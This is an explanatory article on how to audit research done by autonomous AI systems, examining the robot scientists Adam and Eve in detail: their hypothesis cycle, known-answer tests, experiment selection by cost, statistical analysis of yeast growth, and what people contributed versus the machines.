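# What the robot scientists Adam and Eve show about checking research done by autonomous AI agents

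## What a robot scientist is and what checking one involves

A robot scientist is a laboratory automation system whose software forms hypotheses, chooses experiments to test them, runs those experiments on robotic equipment, interprets the results and repeats the cycle. The best-known examples are Adam, which produced claims in 2009 about what certain yeast genes do, and Eve, which produced its first results in 2015 by screening chemical compounds as possible drugs. The computer scientist Ross King built both machines with colleagues in Britain.

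Checking research done by AI has become a pressing problem since Adam and Eve were built. AI systems based on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, now do research too. Some pick their own questions, write their own analysis code and draft the paper. Anyone who wants to rely on such work needs an audit, meaning an examination of both the finding and the process that produced it by someone other than the system. Adam and Eve are relevant because they are old enough for other people to have had time to examine their findings.

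*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a survey by King, supplies much of the vocabulary for such an audit. King credits Adam with being the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, and Eve with setting the pattern for today's self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm chooses each experiment. Adam and Eve are King's own machines, so these claims are not independent assessments. The survey's definitions are still useful, and several of its warnings apply to Adam and Eve as much as to newer systems.

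Two early programs reasoned about scientific data but did not run a laboratory. DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. BACON, by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others, searched numerical data for equations and rediscovered known laws. Żytkow, Zhu and Hussam (1990), in *Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory*, connected a descendant of BACON called FAHRENHEIT to an electrochemical cell. It designed experiments, ran them and built equations from the measurements, while people prepared the samples and occasionally helped. Its equations matched those of a chemist working on the same problem. King counts this as the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly. This loop of experiment and analysis therefore existed well before Adam, but King claims that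 Adam used it to discover something nobody knew.

### The cycle and where it breaks

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the cycle Adam was designed to follow. The computer holds a model of the subject, which for Adam was a logical map of the chemical reactions in yeast. When the map has a gap, the software proposes a fact that would fill it. This is abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation. The software then uses deduction, working out what must follow from given facts and rules, to derive a prediction that an experiment can test. It plans the experiment, the robots run it, and statistical routines compare the measurements with the prediction. The software updates the model with the outcome and uses it to form the next hypothesis. The loop is closed when the results of one experiment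 determine the next without a person deciding in between.

"Every arrow in this loop is a potential failure point," King writes, and the failures differ from step to step.

A hypothesis reached by abduction may be false. Several hypotheses may explain the same observation, and the right one may be missing because the model cannot express it. Adam's model covered reactions but not how proteins called kinases control them, and Sparkes and colleagues attribute a wrong conclusion Adam reached to that omission.

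The choice of experiment depends on the same model. Methods that pick the most informative next experiment save a lot of work when the model is roughly right, but they can do worse than random choice when it is wrong. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett, King and colleagues, 2024) cites simulation studies in which choosing conditions at random worked better than choosing them by theory. These methods also search only within a space of experiments that somebody defined beforehand.

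In the physical work, a robot instructed to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense a different volume because of a blockage or calibration drift, and the command log will still read 100. King therefore ranks the log below a reading from a balance or flow sensor that confirms the transfer.

A correct calculation can still mislead at the interpretation step if it answers the wrong question or uses numbers from a broken instrument. Automation can also produce many false positives because it makes it easy to run many tests. If a program tests 10,000 relationships at the usual 5% threshold and none of them is real, about 500 will look significant by chance. An auditor therefore has to know everything the program tried, including the analyses it dropped.

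Revision may be the hardest step to get right. When a result contradicts a prediction, the hypothesis may be false, but the sample may also be contaminated, the instrument faulty, or a background assumption mistaken. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, in which an experiment tests several assumptions at once. Repeating the work on different equipment helps to distinguish a failed experiment from a false hypothesis, as do positive controls, which are trials where the expected response is already certain.

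A subtler problem is that systems that express belief as probabilities can strongly favor one hypothesis even when all the hypotheses they consider are wrong. Suppose three hypotheses start out equally likely, and the observed result had a 1% chance under the first, 0.2% under the second and 0.1% under the third. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the first hypothesis a probability of about 77%. But the result was very unlikely even under that hypothesis, so it may be sensible to conclude that all three are wrong. King's remedy is to check how well each model predicted the data in absolute terms, and to keep a register of anomalies.

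To find which step went wrong, an auditor needs a provenance record, which links each conclusion to the data, steps and decisions behind it. The early robots kept good records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer systems, describes claims in the Adam and Eve line as "auditable by construction" because the software logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. An auditable claim can still be wrong, but someone who reads a complete log can find where the inference failed.

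### True, new, and the machine's own work

An auditor has to determine whether the finding is true, whether it is new, and whether the machine rather than its builders produced it. People often confuse these questions, but a good answer to one does little to settle the others. For example, the laws that the program BACON found were true but had been known for centuries.

King holds that only a test against nature or a formal proof can show that a claim is true, and that a favourable review by another language model does not count. An auditor checks whether the measurements were sound, whether other explanations fit them, whether an independent group gets the same result, and whether the claim goes beyond the evidence.

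Checking novelty is a different kind of work and mostly means searching. It is not enough that the judge has never seen the idea. King wants the search to cover papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the system could draw on. Those other sources matter for language models, which can repeat an answer from their training text that then looks like a discovery. In *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020) similarly say that a program shows competence when it finds known facts that were hidden from it, but they would not call this a discovery. King thinks the strongest evidence comes from solving an unsolved problem, with the question, the available information and the human contributions recorded before anyone knows the result. Few systems come near this standard. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined,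 38% reported any method of checking novelty, though this figure is rough because the raters agreed less on this item than on simpler ones.

A dispute from autumn 2026 shows that a finding can be real while it remains unclear whether it is new or who made it. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the AI company Anthropic said its biology lab had used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to discover an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen objected that the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, Anthropic's model.

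*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) recounts an objection that Chalmers, French and Hofstadter raised decades ago to crediting discoveries to the programs of Simon, Langley and their collaborators. The three argued that the programs succeeded because their makers already knew the answer and supplied only the relevant data, neatly organised, so people had done much of the discovery before the programs ran. Robots that run real experiments on open problems avoid part of this objection, because nobody knows the answer in advance and can prepare the data to fit it. But people still set the objective and narrow the search to the region worth exploring, manual work that *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) says researchers frequently gloss over.

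Coley and colleagues propose seven questions to ask about any supposedly autonomous discovery: how broad the goal was, how tightly people had constrained the search, how the system selected its experiments, how much better its search was than trying everything, who or what performed the experiments, who or what interpreted the results, and whether the outcome added to wider scientific knowledge. King would also weigh each human contribution by its importance, since replacing a reagent bottle matters far less than supplying the decisive idea. Both schemes produce an itemised account of who did what rather than a yes or no, and people will still disagree about how many of the items the machine must have done itself for the discovery to count as its own.

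### Getting a result again, and measuring the right thing

Much of the checking for truth consists of trying to get the same result again, and "again" covers several different achievements. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, a paper from King's group, use these terms:

- A result is **repeatable** if it recurs in the same laboratory under identical conditions.
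- It is **reproducible** if it recurs in other laboratories under similar conditions.
- It is **robust** if it recurs under a wide range of conditions.

Robots are very good at repeatability, the least demanding of these. As King concedes, a robot can repeat a systematic error very precisely, and a defect in shared software can make several laboratories reproduce the same false result. Agreement between results is therefore stronger evidence when the instruments, people and code differ.

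The terms for checking research cause confusion. Roper and colleagues note that the US National Academies use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from new data. Under these definitions, an AI agent's finding could be reproducible because a second person ran the agent's program and got the same numbers. That check is worth doing, but it doesn't test the original data.

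Repeating an experiment also doesn't show whether it measured the thing in the claim. If someone suspects that an oven runs too hot, a thermometer inside it provides a direct assay, which is a test of the claimed property itself. A burnt cake is indirect evidence, an effect several steps away from the claim. The oven may be too hot, but the cake may also have stayed in too long or the recipe may have had too much sugar. Baking ten more cakes to the same recipe for the same time will produce ten burnt cakes, but this repeatable result still doesn't measure the oven's temperature.

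Adam's experiments tested its claims indirectly. The claims were about which gene encodes which enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, but Adam's instruments measured the cloudiness of a yeast culture as a stand-in for growth. Between the gene and the cloudiness are the enzyme, the reaction and the rest of the cell's chemistry, and a disturbance anywhere along that chain can change the growth. Indirect evidence can still be strong, particularly when several different predictions turn out to be correct and controls have ruled out the obvious alternatives. A direct assay would measure whether the purified enzyme drives the reaction.

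### King's scale of autonomy

There is more to audit when the machine makes more of the decisions. King sorts systems into six levels by what people still do.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Carries out calculations or searches on explicit request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded job, such as analysing a dataset | Define the job, supply the inputs, interpret the output |
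| 2: workflow | Links several jobs; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question and a fixed space of experiments | Set the objective, the possible actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and reports conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
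| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes | Stay out of the discovery process |

The levels measure only human involvement, so a level 5 system can produce worse science than a level 3 system. The numbering also varies between scales, so a level number means little without the name of its scale. King puts the closed loop at level 3, and Ding and colleagues put it at level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), a proposal for large shared research facilities, puts the self-driving laboratory at level 5 and describes that much independence as too risky for such facilities.

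By King's descriptions, Adam and Eve belong at level 3, although a table in the same survey calls Adam's loop "fully autonomous". Adam chose among growth experiments of one general type, and Eve chose compounds and assay conditions. In both cases, people had already decided what could count as an experiment and what the instruments would measure. Coley and colleagues compare a toy slot car that sets its own speed on a fixed track with a self-driving car in a city. Both respond to their surroundings, but the slot car can go wrong in far fewer ways.

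Level 3 systems are easier to audit because the question and the range of permitted experiments are written down before the work starts, so an outsider can compare what the machine did with what it could have done. At level 4 the system forms some of the questions itself. The auditor must also judge whether those questions were worth asking, and whether the system chose them before or after seeing the data that seem to answer them. At level 5 the concepts and methods may also be new, and someone has to validate a new measuring technique before its measurements can support a conclusion. An open-ended research agent is an AI system that takes a broad goal and chooses its own questions, methods and analyses, so neither the question nor the range of experiments is fixed in advance. To learn what such an agent tried and discarded, an auditor has to reconstruct the list from the agent's records,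 if it kept them.

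## 2004: the first robot scientist is tested on problems with known answers

Before Adam, King's group built a simpler, unnamed robot. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) reported that the robot could work out which genes encode which enzymes in one small part of yeast chemistry. Biologists already knew the answers, so the researchers could mark the robot's conclusions right or wrong. A trial like this, on a problem people have already solved, is called a known-answer test. Nobody can check a machine's new finding this way when it is first announced.

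### A pathway with the gene labels removed

Yeast makes three of its amino acids, phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan, through a branching chain of reactions, each driven by an enzyme. If a biologist removes the gene for one enzyme, the chain breaks at that step. The resulting deletion strain cannot grow on a plain medium, but it may grow with an added compound from beyond the break. The lecture slides *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) give the example of a strain that lacks the gene YPR060C. It doesn't grow on the plain medium or with added chorismate, a compound partway down the chain, but it does grow with prephenate, the next compound. The missing enzyme therefore probably turns chorismate into prephenate.

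The robot's software represented this chemistry as a logical model of about ten reactions. To predict whether a strain would grow, it searched for a path from the nutrients in the dish to all three amino acids. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* (Whelan and King, 2008) describes essentially the same procedure in a later and much larger model. That program deletes the reactions that depend on the missing gene, runs every remaining reaction whose ingredients are present, adds the products to the available ingredients, and repeats until no new compounds appear.

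For the test, the researchers removed the links between genes and enzymes from the model but kept the reactions. Each hypothesis put one link back. The program formed its hypotheses by abduction. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) gives an example. The model contains the rule that a cell that grows can make tryptophan, so when a cell does not grow, the program may propose that it cannot make tryptophan.

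The robot worked with eight deletion strains and nine nutrients, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. The researchers allowed nutrients singly or in pairs, which gives 45 possible experiments for each strain and 360 in all. Running every one would have taken more than 180 days. In simulations, five rounds of well-chosen experiments, or about ten days, were enough to solve most of the strains, so the researchers limited the robot to five rounds.

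### Choosing experiments by expected cost

The robot had only five rounds, so its choice of experiments mattered a great deal. It used active learning, which means choosing the next experiments based on a model's predictions and how uncertain they are. It also considered price, because some nutrients cost far more than others. On Aberystwyth's relative scale, anthranilate cost 10, tryptophan 53, indole 190 and phosphoenolpyruvate 9,375.

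Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, set out the rule. Let H be the hypotheses still standing and T the experiments still available. The smallest expected cost of getting down to one hypothesis is

EC(H, T) = min over t in T of [ C(t) + p(t) · EC(H⁺, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) · EC(H⁻, T − t) ]

C(t) is the price of experiment t, and p(t) is the probability that its result is positive. The program calculates p(t) by adding the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict a positive result. H⁺ and H⁻ are the sets of hypotheses that would remain after a positive and a negative result. The expected cost is zero once only one hypothesis remains.

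Computing this exactly means considering every possible sequence of experiments and outcomes, which is generally impractical. The robot used a shortcut that Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues had developed and tested in simulation in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*. For each possible outcome of an experiment, the shortcut estimates how many more experiments would be needed and multiplies that number by the average price of the other experiments. The estimate relies on a result from information theory that singling out a hypothesis of probability p takes about −log₂ p yes-or-no tests, rounded up.

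Suppose eight equally likely hypotheses remain. If four predict growth in an experiment and four predict none, either result halves the number of hypotheses, which yields 1 bit of information. If only one predicts growth, the result has a one-in-eight chance of identifying the correct hypothesis and otherwise rules out just one, so the experiment yields about 0.54 bits on average.

The program estimates that it will need two more tests after the even split. After the lopsided split, it will need none if only one hypothesis survives and an estimated three if seven survive, for an average of 2.625. The table uses an assumed average cost of 53 for later tests and takes its other prices from the Aberystwyth list.

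| | Even split (4 against 4) | Lopsided split (1 against 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Further tests expected | 2 | 2.625 |
| Expected total if each costs 53 now | 53 + 106 = 159 | 53 + 139 = 192 |
| Expected total if the even split costs 190 and the lopsided one 10 | 190 + 106 = 296 | 10 + 139 = 149 |

If prices were equal, the rule would choose the even split, which is the more informative experiment. At these prices it chooses the other one, because the even split saves only 0.625 of a later test, which is worth about 33. The choice depends on what the later tests cost. The nine nutrients on the list cost about 1,177 on average, mostly because of phosphoenolpyruvate. If later tests cost that much, the even split would be worth paying up to about 736 extra for, and the rule would choose it even at 190.

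### How well it did

The researchers compared this strategy with always running the cheapest experiment not yet done, and with choosing at random. According to the abstract of the 2004 paper, the robot's strategy cost a third as much as the cheapest-first strategy and a hundredth as much as random choice. Yuval Dror of the newspaper Haaretz, whose report appears alongside Papello's *Meet the scientist robot*, reports accuracies of 79.5% for the robot's strategy, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice. By Dror's account, the cost ratios are for reaching 70% accuracy, which took the robot half as many experiments as the cheapest-first strategy.

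Much of the hundredfold saving over random choice may come from avoiding one expensive nutrient. Nine of the 45 possible nutrient choices for each strain contain phosphoenolpyruvate, which costs almost fifteen times as much as the next most expensive nutrient. Someone who picks five different experiments at random has about a 69% chance of buying it at least once. The cheapest-first strategy avoids it without any scientific insight, so the threefold saving over that strategy is better evidence that the robot chose well.

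An accuracy of 79.5% also means that about a fifth of the answers were wrong, even though the right answers were available to the program. Noise probably explains a good part of this, because a wrong reading can count against a true hypothesis. King and colleagues put the error in the robot's readings of growth or no growth at about 25%, mostly because the equipment wasn't sterile and the plates contaminated one another.

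The comparison with people was smaller. Craven quotes the paper's description of "initial trials" with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, which found no significant difference between the robot and the best human in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. With nine people, a test could easily miss a real difference. The scoring also favoured the robot's way of choosing experiments. Mike Young, who helped design the human trials and took part in them, told Papello that people tend to choose more expensive experiments when they expect useful results, and the test penalised them for it. Young lost to the robot, which he blamed on pressing a wrong key. The abstract's wording, "competitive with human performance", is fair for this task under this scoring, but the trials don't support a much broader claim.

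### What people still did

The robot pipetted the liquids, and a plate reader next to it measured the yeast. A technician moved the trays in and out of the incubators and carried out several other steps when prompted by the software. King, Liakata and colleagues called the system "semi-automated" in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (2011).

Two press reports from January 2004 quote King describing the human role differently. Process Engineering's *Robot baker* (2004) quotes him as saying there was "no human intellectual input" in designing the experiments or interpreting the data, while Innovations Report's *World's first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab* (2004) quotes him as saying the robot did these things "under our supervision". Both descriptions are defensible, because the software chose the experiment and drew the conclusion without help within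 each round, but people had chosen the pathway, written the model, made the strains, picked the nutrients and decided what form a hypothesis could take. An auditor who heard only the first description would have little idea how much the researchers had decided in advance.

Because some steps were manual, it was unclear whether the cycle would work without a technician. In 2009 the group programmed Adam, which had far more capable hardware, to repeat the task with full automation. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material*, which accompanied Adam's main results, describes the outcome as "slightly better" than the original and as confirming it. This is good evidence that the manual work had not been essential, but it is weaker as a replication because the same group ran the same task with its own machine.

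The repeat used the aromatic amino acid pathway, where the answers were already known. Adam's new hypotheses belonged to a separate, better-known investigation. Sverchkov and Craven's review appears to confuse the two when it describes Adam as looking for unknown genes in the aromatic amino acid pathway.

### What a known-answer test can measure

Testing a robot on problems with known answers is valuable because it gives an error rate. When a robot makes a new claim, an auditor can examine the reasoning and the controls but can't yet say how often claims of that kind turn out to be false. In 2004 the researchers could measure this, and their error rate covered every step from pipetting to inference, including mistakes caused by contaminated plates. They could also be confident that they had hidden the answer, because the program's background knowledge was a small logical model from which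 they could delete a gene's function.

The error rate is only as reliable as the answer key, which had two weaknesses. First, growth tests with the nine nutrients could not always distinguish neighbouring enzymes, so the official solution for some genes lists several candidates. The gene TRP1, for example, encodes one enzyme in the tryptophan branch, but its solution lists three. Four of the eight solutions include at least one enzyme that Aberystwyth's own table of the pathway assigns to other genes. Second, King and colleagues built their "gold-standard" model to fit both existing knowledge and their own growth experiments. A consistent error in those experiments could have affected both the key and the robot's data, causing them to agree because they shared the error.

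The test cases were also easier than the problems that remained. The researchers used only the eight genes, of the 16 or so in the pathway, whose removal produced a strain that plainly failed to grow. Aberystwyth University acknowledges that by 2009 biologists had already found most of the yeast genes whose removal has such a clear effect. Removing the others was likely to change growth only slightly, so Adam needed many repeats and statistical analysis to detect the difference. Problems with known answers tend to be the easier ones, so a system's error rate on them will probably be lower than its error rate on unsolved problems.

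The most serious limit is that the model the researchers supplied already contained the true answer. Aberystwyth describes the task as starting from "a known correct model", so the program only had to choose among possibilities that included the right one. In research on open questions, the right answer may not be among them. When Whelan and King tested the yeast-wide model that Adam later used, it was no better at predicting which genes yeast cannot live without than a rule that always guesses the strain will survive. It did beat that rule at predicting growth on a defined medium, except under the strictest definition of poor growth.

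A recent successor to the 2004 work was also tested on problems with known answers, but on a much larger scale. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same cost rule to a model of the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,515 genes, and cut the cost of optional nutrients by 90% compared with random choice. The program learned from synthetic data: the researchers hid some gene functions in the model, then used the model itself to generate the experimental results. The program's predictions from the full model matched real growth measurements 88.7% of the time. The 90% saving shows that the search is efficient, but not how it would perform in the remaining cases, about 11%, where the model and the bacterium disagree.

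Adam later made a mistake of this kind because its model left out kinases. Repeating the 2004 task could not have exposed the mistake, because the researchers had removed only links that the program could put back. A tougher known-answer test would also remove something the program cannot express, such as a whole control mechanism, and check whether the program reports that none of its hypotheses fits or confidently picks the one that fits best.

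## 2009: how Adam reached its claims about yeast genes

For Adam's main investigation, King's group wanted a problem whose answer wasn't already known. They chose orphan enzymes, which biologists think an organism has although nobody knows which genes encode them. Adam formed hypotheses about these genes by comparing gene sequences across species, and tested them by measuring yeast growth. In April 2009 the group announced that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes in yeast, and that 12 of these hypotheses were new and had passed the test.

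### From a missing gene to a hypothesis

Adam's software started from a logical model of yeast chemistry with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that a cell's reactions consume and produce. According to Aberystwyth University's *Protocol for Hypothesis Generation by BioInformatics*, the network behind the model included 229 reactions for which there was biochemical evidence in yeast but no known gene.

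The purely logical method of 2004 was too slow for a model this large. The group replaced it with a technique that biologists already used to label the genes in newly sequenced genomes. Aberystwyth University gives the steps:

1. Find the reactions in the model that have no gene.
2. Work out which of them would interfere with growth if they stopped.
3. Look up the class of the enzyme, a four-part code that biochemists give to each type of reaction.
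4. Find genes in other organisms that encode an enzyme of that class.
5. Search the yeast genome for similar sequences.
6. Hypothesise that the matching yeast genes encode the missing enzyme.

The last step is abduction. A yeast gene that resembles a gene of known function probably descends from the same ancestral gene, and if both kept the ancestor's function, they do the same job. But genes often duplicate, and a copy can take on a different job. Of the 20 genes Adam tested, 14 have relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome. These relatives also make the experiment harder, because a second gene that does the same job can hide the effect of deleting the first.

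One of the 13 enzymes was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Biochemists had studied it since the 1950s but had not settled which genes encode it. They were interested partly because fungi make lysine differently from animals, and a drug might exploit the difference. Adam's database held only one gene for this class of enzyme, from the brown rat. A similarity search found three yeast genes resembling it, YER152C (the closest match), YJL060W and YGL202W. Adam therefore had three hypotheses, one for each gene.

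Strictly, this enzyme was not an orphan, because the public database KEGG already linked YGL202W to it. A table of predictions from Aberystwyth University also lists a fourth candidate, YHR137W, as untested because the strain was "not recovered".

### Choosing what to add to the dish

As in 2004, the experiments involved adding nutrients to deletion strains. If a hypothesis was right, a compound from near the orphan reaction should affect the deletion strain and ordinary yeast (the wild type) differently. The software collected compounds from the orphan reaction and from reactions up to two links away. For the transaminase, the suitable nutrients available were lysine, saccharopine and 2-aminoadipate.

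Aberystwyth University's *Generating Experiments to test Novel Biology Hypotheses* reports that 895 experiments were possible even with the two-link limit. The group cut the list to the best-ranked genes, then to strains that would grow when taken from the freezer and nutrients that a supplier could deliver. The liquid-handling robot could hold only six nutrients at a time, so experiments that shared nutrients were run together even when that was not the best scientific order. Adam tested about 90 combinations of gene and nutrient.

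Another 24 predicted genes went untested. Ten strains were not recovered, six were not in the collection, four genes ranked too low, three were postponed for lack of time, and one had no available compounds. None of these reasons is related to the results, so the list gives no sign of cherry-picking.

### The experiment on each plate

For each gene and nutrient, Adam used a plastic plate with 96 small wells. The design had two factors, the strain (wild type or deletion strain) and the medium (with or without the nutrient). This gives four combinations, and Adam grew 24 copies of each. A nutrient that helps both strains equally is no evidence for the hypothesis, so the comparison was between two differences:

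(deletion strain with nutrient − deletion strain without) against (wild type with nutrient − wild type without)

Conditions vary slightly across a plate, so a strain that always sat in the better positions would seem to grow better. Adam therefore arranged the wells in six Latin squares, four-by-four blocks in which every combination appeared once in each row and once in each column. This layout would be impractical to set up by hand on 96-well plates, so using a robot allowed a better design as well as faster work.

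The robot took a strain from the freezer, grew it in a rich medium, moved a measured quantity of cells to the test medium and repeatedly recorded the cloudiness of each well. Sparkes and colleagues report that it could run up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days. The software fitted a smooth curve to the readings from each well and reduced the curve to 13 numbers, such as the delay before growth began and the time the population took to double.

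### Deciding whether two strains grew differently

Aberystwyth University's *Procedure to automatically interpret trial results for novel biology* describes how Adam distinguished small differences in growth from noise. For each strain, the software paired each of the 24 wells that contained the nutrient with each of the 24 that didn't, and calculated the differences in the 13 numbers. It then trained a program to judge whether a set of differences came from the deletion strain or the wild type. If the program could tell the two strains apart, they had responded differently to the nutrient.

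That program was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the growth numbers, and Adam used 100 trees. Because a forest can memorise its training data, the software tested it by resampling. In each of 100 rounds, it drew 24 wells at random from each group, allowing repeats, trained the forest on those wells and tested it on the rest. It separated the training and test wells before pairing them, so no well could appear in both sets.

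The resulting accuracy scores are easy to misread. Adam used a standard formula called the .632 bootstrap, which gives the accuracy on unseen wells a weight of 0.632 and the accuracy on training wells a weight of 0.368. A forest that had memorised its training data and guessed blindly on everything else would score

0.368 × 100% + 0.632 × 50% = 68.4%

A useless result therefore scores about 68% rather than 50%. Adam's data fit this calculation, since scores of 67% to 69% mostly had a 25% to 55% probability of arising by chance. By the same arithmetic, a score of 74% means the forest correctly classified about 59% of the wells it was not trained on.

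To find out which scores were significant, the researchers used a Monte Carlo test, which repeats the analysis on randomly labelled data and counts how often the random labels score as well as the real ones. A simpler test would have made weak results look strong by treating the 576 pairs for each strain as independent, even though they came from only 48 wells.

These are the results for the transaminase. Each cell gives the accuracy score and, in brackets, the probability of doing at least that well by chance.

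| Deleted gene | Lysine | Saccharopine | 2-aminoadipate | Published probability for the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YGL202W | 74% (0.03) | 80% (0.00) | 77% (0.01) | below 0.0001 |
| YJL060W | 73% (0.03) | 70% (0.25) | 73% (0.03) | 0.0084 |
| YER152C | 69% (0.35) | 70% (0.28) | 74% (0.02) | 0.0332 |

The evidence is strongest for YGL202W, the gene that KEGG already listed, and weakest for YER152C, the closest match to the rat gene. Only one of the three nutrients had a clear effect on the strain without YER152C. Aberystwyth University's *XHTML representation of automated study of YER152C function* marks the lysine trial as confirmed, although Adam's rule required a significant result and the lysine result was not close to significant. The researchers also ran conventional tests on the growth numbers one at a time and found no differences for YJL060W or YER152C. The forest can detect a pattern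 across several numbers, so this doesn't refute its results, but these two claims depended heavily on one statistical method. The researchers later tested the purified proteins by hand, and the results supported the claims about all three genes.

### Where the figure of 12 comes from

Of the 20 hypotheses, 18 had a published probability below 0.05. Five of those were already known, and Adam had treated them as open questions because its database was incomplete. The researchers thought another, that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase, was probably wrong, which leaves 12.

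Two hypotheses missed the threshold. One, about the gene MEU1, was correct according to earlier literature, so Adam's experiments had failed to detect a true link. The other, about YJL045W, remained unconfirmed. King wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that Adam had confirmed all 20 hypotheses and that seven were already known, but the published table supports neither number.

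Chance alone cannot explain 18 successes. If all 20 hypotheses had been false, about one would have passed a 5% threshold. A strict correction for running 20 tests lowers the threshold to 0.25%, and 13 hypotheses still pass, including eight of the 12 new ones. YJL060W and YER152C are among the four new ones that no longer pass.

A low probability shows that two strains responded differently to a nutrient, but it doesn't show why. BCY1 was the likely mistake even though it had some of the strongest growth evidence, with a top score of 92% and a significant effect from all 11 nutrients. The glutamine results raise a similar doubt. Adam tried this nutrient on eight deletion strains while testing hypotheses about four different enzymes, and six of the strains responded differently from the wild type. Those hypotheses may all be right, but cells use glutamine in many reactions, so deleting any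 of many genes might change how yeast responds to it. The claim that the gene THI22 encodes the enzyme pyridoxal kinase rests on glutamine alone. Adding a strain that lacked some unrelated gene to each plate would have helped separate a specific effect from a general one.

### What people supplied and what Adam did

Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* lists ADAM as the contributor for "automated experimentation" and people for the other tasks. Two of those people, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped to build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the media and growth conditions, according to the University of Cambridge's (2009) announcement of the results.

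| Stage | What people did | What Adam did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chose orphan enzymes in yeast and growth as the measurement | Found the reactions without genes |
| Background knowledge | Built the model, chose the databases, corrected conflicts by hand | Used the model to make predictions |
| Hypotheses | Designed and maintained the search method | Matched genes to enzymes and ranked the matches |
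| Experiments | Set the growth conditions and the two-link limit, supplied strains and nutrients | Proposed nutrients and laid out the plates |
| Laboratory work | Restocked the machine, removed waste, dealt with breakdowns | Grew and measured the yeast |
| Interpretation | Chose the statistical methods | Analysed the curves and marked each hypothesis confirmed or denied |
| Checking | Tested purified proteins and searched the literature | Nothing |

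In practice, the division of work between Adam and people was less clear than a table suggests. Adam's builders called its hardware and software "brittle". It could run for a few days by itself, but they advised keeping a technician nearby. In Scientific American, King said that nobody could set Adam up and come back several weeks later for its conclusions, and that its software modules still needed some human help to work together. The search code from Aberystwyth University contains a list, which someone added by hand, of genes that the program had searched before a computer crashed in December 2006.

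King nevertheless maintained that forming and confirming the hypotheses did not depend on human intellectual or physical effort. This is reasonable if he meant that no person picked YER152C or judged its growth curves, but harder to accept for the whole investigation, because people had set up so much beforehand.

### One round of testing or many?

The University of Cambridge's announcement said that Adam "repeated the cycle". Adam did this when it reran the 2004 task. Aberystwyth University's *Procedure to automatically interpret trial results aaa* says that growth results went back into the program as examples for forming the next hypotheses.

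For the new claims, by contrast, the software generated all the candidate experiments for the orphan enzymes in one step, before Adam had any results from them. The study of YER152C consisted of a single cycle, with one hypothesis, three nutrient trials and a conclusion. King's Scientific American article can give another impression, because it follows the transaminase example with a description of the 2004 rule, under which Adam picks the series of experiments that should eliminate wrong hypotheses most cheaply. For the orphan enzymes, the written procedure ranked experiments by how well the gene matched and how close the nutrient was to the reaction, then adjusted the order to suit the equipment.

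Adam also had little ability to revise its model. *Automating the Development of Metabolic Network Models* (Rozanski, Bragaglia and colleagues, 2015), which King co-wrote, says that Adam "lacked general revision capabilities". It could add a missing link between a gene and an enzyme, but it could not remove a reaction that was wrong. King worked on that problem separately with Ray and Whelan. Their paper, *Automatic Revision of Metabolic Networks through Logical Analysis of Experimental Data*, describes a method that can remove information as well as add it.

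So Adam demonstrated a closed loop on questions with known answers, but made its new claims in essentially one round of testing. This makes the claims easier to audit in one respect, because the hypotheses and predictions existed before the data and Adam could not reshape a question to suit a result. But with only one round, Adam also could not follow up a suspicious success. After BCY1 responded to all 11 nutrients, a good next experiment would have looked for a broader explanation than a missing glutaminase, but Adam had no way to propose one.

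### Whether the answers were already in the set-up

In the 19th century, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist*, the science writer Yong (2009) applied this objection to Adam, arguing that the answers were effectively hidden in the information its builders had given it.

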